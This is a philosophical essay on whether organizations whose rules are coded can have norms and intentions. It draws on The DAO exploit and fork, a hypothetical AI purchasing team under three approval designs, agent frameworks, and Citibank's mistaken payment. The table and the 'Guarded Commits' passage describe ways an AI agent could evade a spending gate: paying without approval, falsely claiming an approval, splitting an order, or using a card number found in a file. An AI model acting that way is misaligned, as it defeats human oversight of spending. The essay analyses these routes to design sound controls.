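Buterin's post of 17 June also proposed a "soft fork". Miners, whose computers add new blocks of transactions to the ledger, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would freeze the money without reversing anything. A week later, Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, wrote that people disagreed about how to fix the problem and even about whether there was one. On 28 June, Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, warned that the soft fork software had a flaw that let people make miners run code without paying for it. The developers then gave up on the soft fork.

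The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that would make old and new software disagree about the ledger. Wilcke (2016) published the specification in *To fork or not to fork* on 15 July. At block 1,920,000, all ether in a list of accounts would move to a new contract, from which members could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 tokens. At that rate, 1.15 billion tokens come to about 11.5 million ether. The rest, including a surcharge that late buyers had paid, would go to the fund's curator to distribute. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could decide whether to fork. The developers therefore let an online poll, with votes weighted by how much ether people held, set the default in their software. Users could override that default.

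The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether out of the attacker's and the rescuers' contracts, and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new version. About 4.5 million ether had already gone back to token holders. He called the transfer an "irregular state change", meaning that no ordinary transaction had produced it.

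A minority kept using the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic, and declared that the blockchain "represents absolute truth". Everybody who had held ether before the fork now held it on both ledgers, as Buterin (2016) told users on 26 July in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. The DAO's program was also on both, with the same code and the same history up to block 1,920,000. The members got their money back on the new ledger, but on Ethereum Classic the attacker kept what he had taken.

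### Whether a norm has to be breakable

No token holder could make The DAO pay a contractor without a quorum. Some philosophers would say that the quorum rule was therefore never a norm for token holders, because a norm binds only those who can violate it. Christine Korsgaard wrote in 1997 that imperatives are addressed to beings who may follow them or not, and that it must be possible for a rational being to disobey. An example from Fix's *The Error Condition* (2019) illustrates the idea. If fruit fell faster than a supposed law of gravity allowed, we would conclude that somebody had got the law wrong, whereas if a driver in America keeps to the left, we conclude that the driver is wrong. By this test the quorum rule looks more like gravity, because if The DAO had paid someone on a 10% turnout, a programmer would have concluded that she had misread the code.

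Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, doubted that norms need to be breakable in this way. Fix explains that Lavin separated several readings of the requirement. On the "logical" reading, a principle applies to an agent only if some kind of action would violate it, whether or not the agent can do it. The quorum rule meets this condition, because a payment on a 10% turnout would violate it. On the "imperatival" reading, the agent must also be able to do the forbidden thing, so the rule fails as a norm for token holders. A stronger version of this reading, which Lavin thought was Korsgaard's, requires that the agent be able to go wrong in a practical way, not only through a false belief.

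Lavin rejected the strong version for two reasons. It would mean that a perfectly rational agent, who always acted correctly, was subject to no principles. It would also undermine the project, which Korsgaard shares, of deriving norms from what agency is. That project explains why agents are committed to following certain principles by treating the capacity to act as partly a capacity to follow them. If the capacity to act were also partly a capacity to violate those principles, it would no longer explain why agents are committed simply to following them.

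Fix accepts this criticism but thinks that Lavin's own view is open to it too. He thinks the mistake is to treat going wrong as something one does, alongside going right. A person who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 has no second ability to add incorrectly, but has badly exercised the only one she has. If he is right, whether token holders had the *power* to break the quorum rule may be the wrong question. Fix also holds that only organisms have capacities that can go well or badly in this sense. That would mean The DAO's program, and presumably any AI agent, is not subject to norms, whether or not anybody had coded its rules.

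Alternatively, the requirement may come from how people respond to one another. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure (2009)*, a philosophy dissertation, denies that Wittgenstein's points about rules can support it, and looks instead to what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment. We resent people for treating us badly when they could fail us and did. Many token holders presumably resented the attacker, but they would have held him to the norm against taking other people's money. He could break that norm, and in their view he had, even though the program allowed everything he did.

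The better reply to the argument, though, comes from Hart's account of rules that confer powers. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart considers a legislature that passes a measure by majority vote. He points out that those who voted for it have not "obeyed" the majority rule, and those who voted against it have neither obeyed nor disobeyed it. A vote that falls short of a majority or lacks a quorum simply fails to make a law.

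Hart argues that rules like these are not orders, because invalidity is not a punishment. We can take the punishment away from a criminal law and still understand what the law forbids, but if we take invalidity away from a quorum rule, no rule is left. Likewise, football would have no scoring rule if missing the goal also scored a point. So the quorum rule at a human company is no more breakable than the one in The DAO's code. If recognition rules must be breakable to be norms, then Gulf had no such norms either, and the argument would count against human companies as well as The DAO.

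Hart's reply doesn't cover everything. A $500 spending limit can be a duty, and people can break duties unless code prevents it. Hart also thought that rules conferring powers are always connected with duties, and he called them "recipes for creating duties", though he admitted the phrase was inexact. At Gulf, the executives' vote creates duties for the managers who carry out the decision, and a manager can neglect them. At The DAO, the vote would have moved the money without anyone having to perform a duty. A vote there could still have created duties for the contractor, who might have failed to deliver, and according to the wiki, members could then choose a replacement. But these duties would have fallen on outsiders, and the code had removed most of the ways a member could fail the organization.

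### Whether The DAO could get its own rules wrong

Suppose a company tells its bookkeeper to round every invoice to the nearest dollar, and she mistakenly rounds $10.80 down to $10. If the company's rule were instead "whatever the bookkeeper writes is the correct amount", she could not make this kind of mistake, but she would also have no rounding rule to follow. The terms of The DAO seem to create the same situation. If the code is the only rule and also determines what happens, then whatever happens follows the rule, and the 3.6 million ether left the fund correctly. On this argument, an organization that can't get its own rules wrong has no rules that guide it, and so it lacks the kind of standards that an agent with intentions has.

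Saying that the DAO's code had a bug implies that it malfunctioned, which raises the question of what makes something a malfunction. Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in his work on Wittgenstein, including a 1982 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's treatment of rules. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains how it applies to computers. Kripke invented an operation, "quaddition", that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 for larger ones. Suppose a machine that has always given correct sums is given bigger numbers than before and outputs 5. It might be adding incorrectly, or it might be quadding correctly. We can call the output a malfunction only if we already know that the machine was running a program for addition,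 and we can't learn that from its past behavior.

Physical machines can also break. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules (2012)*, a chapter on Kripke's argument, concerns the gap between a physical computer and the abstract machine it is supposed to embody. This gap hardly mattered for The DAO, because many computers ran the same instructions and compared the results, so a faulty result from one of them would have been rejected. The dispute was also not about whether the computers had executed the code correctly.

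The quaddition problem recurs between the code and the organization's rule. One possible rule is that a leaving member takes her share once. Another is that she takes her share as many times as she can ask for it before the program cancels her tokens. If nobody had yet asked twice, everything the program had done was consistent with both. The code misstated the organization's rule if it was the first, and stated it exactly if it was the second. Examining how the program works cannot settle which rule the organization had, because the program works the same way in either case.

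*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes an artefact that fails to do what it is supposed to do from one that does it but also has unintended effects. The split function belongs to the second type, because it let members leave with their own share but also let one of them leave with other people's. The distinction does not remove the problem, though, because applying it requires knowing what the function was supposed to do, and under the terms no statement of that outside the code had authority.

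People had a view about it anyway. Tual's assurance that the fund was not at risk makes sense only if he thought that draining it was contrary to how it should work, whatever the code allowed. The Ethereum Foundation's published specification of the fork refers to "stolen" funds, although nothing in the code defined theft. Even those who stayed with Ethereum Classic could believe that the drain was wrong and still deny that anybody was entitled to undo it. Their declaration defends a ledger free from "third party interference" and also from fraud.

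So the argument from error is sound for an organization whose only standard is its code, but writing "the code controls" does not make the code an organization's only standard. Hart's rule of recognition, which exists only because officials use it, explains why. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he observes that people mostly use this rule without stating it, as players use a scoring rule without reciting it. The DAO's official rule was that the code controls, but the rule most miners applied on 20 July was closer to "the code controls unless the result is bad enough".

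Lawyers who worked on later DAOs tried to write such exceptions down. Hinkes discusses MetaCartel, an organization that adopted "qualified code deference". The group LexDAO (2022) proposed to Wyoming's legislature that a DAO should declare how far it defers to code. The options ranged from letting code run nearly everything, with people intervening only in an emergency, to letting a traditional written agreement control, with code helping with things like voting. Under a middle option, people would mostly leave the code alone but update it occasionally. Under any of these options, the organization can treat an outcome of its code as a mistake by its own standards, which The DAO's terms did not allow.

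The argument also doesn't cover every kind of failure, because an organization can fail in its aims without misapplying a rule. If The DAO had put a million ether into a company that went bankrupt the next week, the vote would have been valid and the payment correct, but the fund would have failed to make money for its members. Pettit's bottle-righting robot can fail in this way too, by knocking a bottle off the table. If he is right that the robot is an agent, then an organization can be an agent without being able to misapply its own rules.

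### Whether the drain was The DAO's act

French's theory lets us redescribe members' acts as the organization's if they went through its decision structure. The attacker's act went through The DAO's code, which raises the question of whether The DAO itself gave him 3.6 million ether.

Even if we accept that the code was the DAO's whole structure, the drain was one member's act and not a decision by the fund to pay him. The code had a procedure for the fund to decide on payments, which required a majority and a quorum, but the attacker used the procedure for a single member to leave. When a customer takes $200 from a cash machine, we don't say that the bank decided to give her $200, and we wouldn't say it decided to give her $2,000 if a faulty machine paid out that much.

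The case would have been harder if the attacker had found a way to register a funding proposal as passed when nobody had voted for it. The code would then have classified the payment as a decision of The DAO, and anyone who thought the code settled everything would have to agree. French would disagree, because his test also requires a decision to fit the organization's policy, a requirement that was never in the code. The DAO existed to invest in projects that might earn a return, and giving a third of the fund to a stranger for nothing does not fit that purpose.

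The members had not voted for the rescue or given the rescuers power to act for the fund. On Ludwig's view, an organization acts through people in roles whose power others accept, and neither the attacker nor the rescuers had such a role. Neither act was therefore a corporate decision, although the rescue seems closer to one because the hackers behind it were trying to save the members' money.

### Where the intention was

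If The DAO intended anything, it intended to invest its members' ether for a profit. It never made an investment, so there is little evidence that it had this intention as an organization. The attack is still informative because, on Bratman's account, an intention should lead an agent to protect its plans when something threatens them. The program kept executing splits while the ether drained away, and it had no way to detect that the loss would leave the fund unable to invest. The members could have voted, but the code required a two-week debating period for ordinary proposals, and the attacker had finished by then. A vote also couldn't have taken the ether back from the child DAO.

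The reaction came from people acting outside the coded procedure. This doesn't quite show that The DAO's intention was in its members all along and that the fork carried it out. The poll counted ether rather than DAO tokens, so people with no money in the fund could vote, and the miners who made the fork effective did not have to be members. The members wanted their money back, but so do the creditors of a failed bank when the government steps in, and we don't usually call the rescue an act of the bank.

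Hart's discussion of courts offers a closer comparison. If an English county court makes an order that it has no power to make, the order stands until a higher court quashes it, unlike a will without witnesses, which is simply void. The attacker's transfers also stood, for 33 days, until the fork set them aside. But a higher court gets its power from rules that existed before the case, whereas nobody had the power to correct The DAO's ledger until most of the people who ran Ethereum agreed to act as if they had it.

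This result is awkward for the strengthening thesis, that coding makes an organization's conduct depend more firmly on its structure. The DAO's structure was about as firm as a structure can be. Getting around it took a month of argument and a change to the whole of Ethereum. Yet the structure protected the outcome of a theft as firmly as it would have protected an investment. The DAO had no way to detect, in time to act, that its conduct no longer served its purpose.

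The case does not fit the undermining thesis much better. On that thesis, people whose rules are in code should stop treating anything as a standard, because the code works without them. The token holders had left nearly everything to the code, under terms that made it final, yet many people still thought something had gone wrong. People kept their standards, but coding the rules left the organization with no procedure for applying them.

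## A purchase request in an AI team

The DAO's program could count votes, but it could not judge whether a payment served the fund's purpose. Developers who build an organization out of AI agents have more options, because a language model can at least attempt such a judgment. They can leave a decision to a model, hard-code it, or hard-code the steps around a model's judgment. Their choice affects which agents can refuse a decision and whether anything in the organization could count as its reason for the decision.

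In a hypothetical example, a company that stores photographs for its customers uses a team of AI agents to make its office purchases. On a Friday afternoon, the purchasing agent learns that a backup drive has started producing errors. A new drive costs $800, and the company requires a manager's approval for anything above $500. The manager is also an AI agent.

### The parts of an AI team

The language model behind each agent has a prompt and a set of tools, which are pieces of ordinary code, such as a function that makes a payment. The model only produces text, so to make a payment it writes a request that names the tool, the amount and the payee. The surrounding program reads the request and runs the tool. There is therefore always some code between what an agent writes and what happens in the world. Hard-coded rules are part of the program that handles the model's output, and prompted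 rules are part of the text the model is given.

The team also needs an orchestrator, which may be ordinary code or another model. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes teams in which one agent talks to the user and passes the task to an orchestrator, which divides it among agents such as a planner, a retriever and a verifier. The paper also compares such teams with companies, where management sets the goals and directors oversee the company. In an AI team, a user or provider sets the goals and the creators of the platform oversee the team. On that comparison, the manager agent at the photograph company is a manager only in a limited sense, because it can judge whether a purchase serves the company's aims, but the human staff chose those aims.

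### One request, three designs

In the prompted design, the purchasing agent's prompt requires the manager agent's approval for purchases above $500, but the payment tool pays any amount. In the gated design, code keeps the payment tool locked for amounts above $500 until the manager agent returns "approved". The formula design has no approver. Code makes the payment if the seller is on an approved list and the price is at most a tenth of what remains in the month's budget. The code therefore pays for the drive if $9,000 remains, which sets the ceiling at $900, but not if $7,000 remains, which lowers it to $700.

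| | Prompted design | Gated design | Formula design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent can refuse | The purchasing agent can refuse to buy. The manager can say no, but the tool will still pay. | The purchasing agent can refuse to ask. The manager can stop the payment. | The purchasing agent can refuse to submit the request. No agent can stop a payment that fits the formula. |
| How an agent can evade the rule | Pay without asking, or claim an approval that never came. | Split the order into two of $400, or describe it misleadingly. | Split the order, or hold it back until the new month's budget arrives. |
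| What can go wrong | The purchasing agent forgets the rule or misreads the manager's reply. | The manager approves without checking, or the code misreads its reply. | The formula leaves out something important, such as a spare drive in the cupboard. |
| What could be the organization's reason | What the two agents wrote about the failing drive. | The manager's grounds for approving. | The purchasing agent's grounds for asking, or the staff's grounds for choosing the formula. |

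If all goes well, the prompted design works much like Gulf's board. The purchasing agent asks, the manager replies that customers' photographs are at risk, and the purchasing agent pays. The decision has passed through the right roles and fits the company's policy of keeping photographs safe.

Suppose instead that the manager says no and the purchasing agent pays anyway. At Gulf, lawyers would have retracted a letter that Z sent without authority. The AI team would need a similar check, perhaps a bookkeeping agent that compares payments with approvals and asks the seller to refund any payment that wasn't approved. Without such an agent or a human checking, the $500 rule is only a sentence in one agent's prompt. The manager's refusal then has no more effect than the refusals in the consultancy of AI agents, where the other agents carried on without the one that refused.

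Prompted rules are also unreliable. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model can only follow such a rule with some probability, because everything it writes is sampled from a range of possible outputs. They describe instructions with more than twenty rules, of which the model attends to some and has forgotten others by the fifth step. Even a small error rate adds up. If an agent keeps the $500 rule 99 times out of 100, and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of making 100 such purchases without a lapse. Qi and colleagues conclude that a workflow can guarantee its rules only if "the rules are not asked of the model at all".

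But human employees forget rules too, and French's theory was meant for organizations made up of people. An organization with an unreliable member can still have intentions if other members notice and correct the lapses.

In the gated design, the manager's "no" can stop the purchase, but only if the code interprets the reply correctly. A program that just searches for the word "approved" would also pay if the manager wrote "not approved", and it might ignore the condition in "approved if the seller accepts returns". The company would then have good grounds for denying that it decided to buy the drive, because the manager had refused the purchase or had not fully accepted it.

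Even when the code works, it checks only that the manager agent returned the word "approved". The manager could return it after weighing the risk to the photographs, or because its training has made it agreeable. (The case of Citibank's mistaken payment covers what makes an approval informed.) We can test this by varying the request. If the manager would also have approved an $800 coffee machine to protect the photographs, its approval is little evidence of why the company bought the drive. If it would have refused the coffee machine, its judgment connects the purchase to the policy, a connection that was missing when Gulf's executives tossed coins. In that case, the code covers the procedural kind of French's recognition rules, and the manager's judgment covers the policy kind.

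Nobody makes that judgment in the formula design. The code pays because $800 is less than a tenth of the remaining budget, which explains why the company allowed the purchase but not why it wanted a drive. The code would also have paid for the coffee machine. If the company had a reason for buying this drive, it must have been the purchasing agent's reason. No other member considered the purchase, so it is hard to reject Velasquez's suspicion in this case that an organization merely carries out what a member intends.

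The staff who wrote the formula had reasons too, such as keeping spending in proportion to the budget. Many insurers pay small claims automatically. We can say that such an insurer intends to pay all small claims that meet its conditions, and that it paid Mrs. Jones's claim as part of carrying out that intention, even if it never considered her in particular. Bratman's planning theory allows for such general intentions. So an intention to pay for whatever meets the conditions fits the formula design fairly well, but an intention to replace the drive fits it badly.

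Whether the formula expresses the company's policy or only a programmer's preference depends partly on who may change it. *Governing Governance* distinguishes how rule-makers should design rules from how they can enact them. A government, for example, can legislate only through its own procedures. If any programmer can change "a tenth" to "a third" without asking anyone, the formula is harder to attribute to the company.

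### What the frameworks put in code

Real frameworks mix these designs. In LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, the developer lays out the team's work as a graph. Its nodes are steps, and its edges determine which step comes next. Some edges always lead to the same step, while conditional edges call a function that chooses among several steps, often based on what a model has just written.

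LangGraph also lets a developer pause the graph inside a step, according to LangChain's *Interrupts*. The program then saves its state and waits indefinitely for outside input. LangChain's *add human in the loop* describes how to use this for approvals. The graph stops before a critical action, and if the reviewer rejects the action, the developer can have the graph skip it and take another path. The documentation describes human reviewers, but a developer could supply a manager agent's answer instead, which would produce the gated design.

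Leanpub's *Human-in-the-Loop Patterns* points out that after the pause, the graph passes "reject" and "approve" to the waiting step in the same way. The developer has to write the code that treats them differently. In Searle's terms, "reject" counts as a refusal in this team only because somebody wrote a rule that makes it one.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, leaves more of the routing to models. One agent can pass a conversation to another through a "handoff". OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the model receives each handoff as a tool, with a name like "transfer_to_refund_agent", and that the developer gives each agent a list of the handoffs it can use. The model chooses whether and when to use one, so it can pick the wrong agent, but only from that list. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes a similar arrangement in another framework, where an agent can hand over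 only to agents named in the same configuration file.

A developer can let the main agent call specialists as tools instead of handing over the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. If the purchasing agent hands the conversation about the $800 request to the manager, the manager can decide whether to buy the drive. If it calls the manager as a tool, it gets back an opinion that it can ignore, so the manager is only an adviser unless code also blocks the payment until the manager approves.

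Willison notes in *OpenAI Agents SDK* that the library also includes guardrails. These check what goes into or comes out of an agent and can halt the run. The check may be a few lines of code or a second model. With a second model, no agent can override the stop once the check has failed, but whether it fails is again a matter of judgment.

CrewAI, another framework, can run tasks in a fixed order or use a manager agent that assigns tasks and reviews the results. The title "manager" can mislead, because reviewing work does not give the agent control of the company's money. Unless the developer also locks the payment tool, a CrewAI team with a manager is closer to the prompted design than to the gated one.

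Qi and colleagues say that every major framework makes the model the orchestrator, but this is too sweeping because LangGraph has fixed edges. Their alternative puts the program in charge, though the program can still use a model's answer to choose the next stage. This is similar to a handoff, since in both cases the developer fixes the options and the model picks one.

A gate also works only if the agent can't get around it. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) observe that the use of AI agents has separated approval from the power to act. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, the person who approved a change usually also held the login needed to put it into effect. Now an agent may hold the login while a human reviews the change somewhere else, so the agent could go ahead without approval. Likewise, if the purchasing agent can find the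 company's card number in a file, it can type the number into the seller's website, and the gate then constrains it no more than a prompted rule would.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose giving the login only to the program that checks approvals. They consider a log entry such as "Alice approved" insufficient because it doesn't identify what she approved. The record must match the exact item, the version of the policy in force and the route the request took. Any later change to the item cancels the approval, so an agent could not get approval for a drive and then order a coffee machine. They tested the design by replaying 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, and by planting faults in artificial plans, which their program rejected. They did not compare it with an approval system in use, so the results are evidence only that the design is feasible. The design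 also lets a coded rule take the approver's place, for example by accepting changes to documentation without review, so one system can both enforce approvals and grant some of them automatically.

Companies also hard-code rules for their human members. The owner of a project on GitHub can block changes to its main version until a reviewer approves them. Payment software in an accounts department often holds a large payment until a second employee confirms it, which puts the clerk in much the same position as the purchasing agent in the gated design. French's argument applies in the same way to a company with such software, so hard-coding alone cannot distinguish AI organizations from human ones.

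### The electronic fish market

Hard-coded rules for groups of programs are older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers in Catalonia built an electronic version of the fish auction in the port of Blanes, where the price falls until a buyer accepts it. The electronic buyers could be programs written by different people, so the organizers couldn't assume they would follow the rules. Each buyer therefore communicated with the market through an intermediary program that passed on only the messages the rules allowed at that moment, so a bid for a crate already sold never reached the auctioneer.

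The researchers generalized the idea into electronic institutions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes these as machine-readable specifications of roles and norms, together with middleware, which is software that sits between the agents. In a human market, someone can shout a bid after the sale, but the rule about late bids means it doesn't count, and the auctioneer has to ignore it. Hard-coding that rule in middleware prevents agents from making the invalid bid at all.

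That works well for messages, because a program can easily check whether a bid is in order, but it is harder to check whether the fish is fresh. Researchers also disagreed about whether prevention is desirable when it is possible. The main objection was that it leaves no room for justified exceptions. Suppose the service that runs the photograph company's manager agent fails on Friday night, and the old drive is close to breaking. In the prompted design, the purchasing agent can buy the new drive and explain itself on Monday, but in the gated design it can't, and the customers may lose their photographs. However, an agent that is free to make exceptions can make bad ones and claim they were emergencies.

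Sanctions can fail too, because someone has to notice the violation. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* gives an example with three robots and six offices, where no robot may enter an office that another one occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Two robots enter an occupied office through corridors without cameras, and a monitor that uses only the camera footage and its records of where the robots were finds no violation. The paper's solution is to infer the unseen movements from what the cameras record. Purchases are easier to monitor, since nearly all appear on a bank statement.

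Sanctions also affect only those who care about them. Ghoroghi makes this point about electronic institutions, whose penalties work only if the agents value something the institution controls. A fine might not deter a language model that has no money of its own. Experiments are needed to show how the same AI agents behave under rules that are merely stated and under rules with penalties.

Ghoroghi proposes to combine prevention with appeals. In his invented example, an agent that runs an office building offers to save electricity on a summer afternoon by letting the rooms warm up. A checking program predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor and adds a one-degree margin for error. The total of 28.5 degrees exceeds an absolute limit of 28, so the program blocks the plan and reports why. Within half a minute, the agent submits a milder plan that starts by cooling the building in advance, and the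 program accepts it. The agent's operator could have appealed the refusal to human auditors, and compensation would have followed if the program had been wrong.

For the building's carbon limit, the institution instead audits emissions later and penalizes an agent that keeps missing the target, because one afternoon adds little to the total and the forecasts are uncertain. Ghoroghi would prevent an action only when the harm is immediate, the people harmed can't renegotiate, and a program can check the action in time. By this standard, the $500 limit looks like a candidate for auditing, since the company can usually return a drive. A large, irreversible transfer would warrant a check that can block it beforehand.

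His scheme is a proposal that he doesn't claim to have tested on a real building. But it includes a procedure that The DAO lacked for declaring an outcome of the code a mistake. If the photograph company's staff can review a refusal and declare it wrong, the company has a standard that its code can fail to meet, even though no agent can break the coded rule. Hard-coded rules can therefore coexist with the kind of norm that the undermining thesis says they drive out.

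### Code and models as orchestrators

The strengthening thesis, by contrast, predicts that an organization's conduct will be steadier if code runs its procedures. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) tested something close to this. Its system uses a language model to translate programs from COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on, into Python, a modern one.

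Lwin and Kumar ran the system in two ways, with the same models, prompts, tools and source programs. In one, code fixed the order of the steps, from applying the model's edits to validating and testing the result, and set when to retry and when to stop. In the other, the model made all these choices. They used a public suite of 382 COBOL programs with tests and repeated each translation several times with three models from 2025. They measured accuracy as the share of tests on which the translation gave the same output as the original.

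| Model | Who ran the steps | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst tenth of runs | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
| | Model | 95.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |

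The clearest difference was in cost. For programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost more than $140 when the model ran the steps and about $40 when code did. Lwin and Kumar also conclude that code is more robust, because its accuracy was slightly higher, especially in the worst runs, but these differences are less than one percentage point and the paper gives no margins of error. The model had the higher share of runs that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The paper's counts of individual tests are inconsistent. For the code-run translations, it lists 201 failures in one group of programs but only 154 overall.

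If the figures are right, the bad runs were slightly less bad with code in control, but the model more often got a program completely right. The first result mildly supports the strengthening thesis. The second is more relevant to Pettit's test for an agent, which is whether it can pursue its goals as circumstances vary. A model that chooses its own repairs can respond to an unexpected error in a way that nobody wrote into the procedure, and Lwin and Kumar connect the higher success rate with this adaptability.

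The experiment involved one agent rather than a team. Translation also suits fixed procedures unusually well, because it has clear stages and the result can be checked with tests. Lwin and Kumar expect models to be more useful as orchestrators in open-ended work. Buying a drive has clear stages too, but the company can't run tests to find out whether it should have bought one.

Qi and colleagues report a larger advantage for code. Their system, in which a program runs the loop and calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 for judgments, completed 86.8% of OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, using 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. Qi and colleagues didn't run both systems under the same conditions, so the gap may have causes other than whether the program or the model controlled the loop.

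### Whether the teams are agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a more formal way to compare the three designs. It counts a group as an agent if treating the group's joint behavior as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what the group does, even when somebody intervenes, for instance by changing prices or how one member behaves.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a learning program with two parts. A critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Together they choose whatever brings the most reward, although neither part aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple version, that a model with a single reward-seeking agent makes the same predictions as the detailed model with two parts.

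Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish between an input and a rule. In the purchase example, the formula responds differently to an $800 request and a $1,000 request, but it applies the same rule to both. They define an agent as a part of a system whose rule is always the best one for some goal, given how the rest of the system works. Anything meets this definition for a goal that ranks all outcomes equally, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its rule changes in response to at least some changes elsewhere in the system. They prove that a group whose parts all have fixed rules can't be a non-trivial agent. The proof assumes that the simplified model of the group is accurate under interventions, that each intervention in this model corresponds to a possible one in the real system, and that the simplified model doesn't merge inputs that the detailed model keeps separate.

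Suppose a seller on the approved list starts shipping defective drives. The formula keeps paying for them, so on its own it is not a non-trivial agent. The team might still be one if the purchasing agent reads the complaints and stops ordering from that seller, because the proof doesn't apply to a group with a part that adapts.

The prompted and gated designs both contain a manager and a purchasing agent that could adapt in this way, so the account does not distinguish them in principle. The teams would differ on this account if somebody replaced the purchasing agent with one that ignored its prompt, since only the prompted team would start paying for things the manager had refused. But this difference concerns which member the team's conduct depends on. The account is based on behavior, so a team is equally an agent under a prompted or a coded limit if it pursues its goal equally well.

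Once trained, a language model such as the manager responds to a given text with fixed probabilities. If everything the manager reads counts as input, its rule never changes, and it is no more a non-trivial agent than the formula is. It counts as adapting only if the modeller treats the complaints about the seller as changing its rule. But the modeller could equally say that a smaller budget changes the formula's rule from "pay up to $900" to "pay up to $700". The manager and the formula then differ only in degree, by how many kinds of change each can respond to.

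The account does not identify the company's reason for buying the drive either. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that different goals can predict the same behavior. A team that wants to protect photographs and a team that wants to spend its hardware budget might both buy the drive. The account also attributes goals rather than settled plans, and Bratman holds that intentions are plans.

Their simulation of voting suggests a more promising way to compare the teams. They modelled five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that each chose how much to pollute, and then changed the citizens' preferences. When each country followed its median vote, treating it as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels with 88.6% less error than assuming nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, treating it as an agent gave predictions 9.3% worse than that assumption.

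Suppose several agents at the photograph company can request purchases. Under the formula, the money goes to whichever agent first requests something that meets the conditions, which is close to letting a random citizen decide. A manager that weighed every request against the same aims could make the team's spending look much more like the choices of one agent, provided its refusals took effect. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so. One way to apply it would be to change the requesting agents' goals and check whether a single goal still predicted the company's purchases.

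## Citibank's mistaken payment and what ratification requires

The gate in an AI purchasing team can check that the approver answered "approved", but not what the approver thought it was approving. Human organizations have the same problem. In August 2020 three people approved a payment of almost $900 million by Citibank, all believing that only about $8 million would leave the bank. The case shows that people can have the power to approve a payment and follow the procedure without understanding what they are approving.

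### How the money left the bank

The cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders in 2016, and Citibank passed Revlon's payments on to them. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan tried the dispute over the mistaken payment and reconstructed the events in his February 2021 opinion.

On 11 August 2020, some of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares in a new one, and Citibank was to pay out the interest earned so far. Its loan software, Flexcube, had no easy way to do this for an unfinished loan. The staff therefore entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, which triggered the interest payments, and tried to divert the principal (the borrowed sum) to one of the bank's internal accounts.

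To divert the principal to an internal account, the people processing the payment had to change three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The employee who entered the transaction changed only PRINCIPAL. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reproduces the screen, which shows the principal plainly marked for an internal account, with an instruction to overwrite the default. Anyone who didn't know about the other two fields would have thought the entry was correct.

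Citibank called its approval procedure "six-eye" because three people had to look at each such payment. One employee entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave the final approval. The first two worked in India for Wipro, an outsourcing company, and the manager worked for Citibank in the United States. Furman found that all three people believed setting PRINCIPAL was enough, although the bank's manual required all three fields to be set. The manager approved the payment by email and remarked that the principal was going to the internal account. Flexcube also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. The staff expected this warning because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

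The employee who entered the payment noticed the mistake during a routine review the next morning. The manager at first reported that the software was broken, and the bank began asking the lenders to return the money.

Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest but sent about $894 million, an overpayment of about $886 million. The law firm Choate (2022) reports that lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while fund managers acting for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million.

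According to Lincoln Daily News, the fund managers argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed and had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake. Judge Furman let them keep the money, but the Second Circuit overturned his ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) because the debt was not due for another three years. Both courts treated the payment as a mistake and disagreed only about who should bear the loss.

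### Valid and informed approval

A *valid approval* has effect under the organization's structure, whatever the approver knew or thought. An *informed approval* is a valid approval from somebody who knew the material facts and could have refused for a reason. The Citibank manager could have refused with good reason, since a bank does not normally repay a customer's loan with its own money. But he didn't know that the principal was about to leave the bank, so his approval was not informed.

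Citibank intended that day to pay the interest and keep the principal. On Bratman's account, an intention guides later conduct, and this one did. When the staff discovered that the principal had gone, they treated it as a departure from the plan and tried to get the money back. If the bank had intended to repay the loan, it would presumably have asked Revlon for $886 million.

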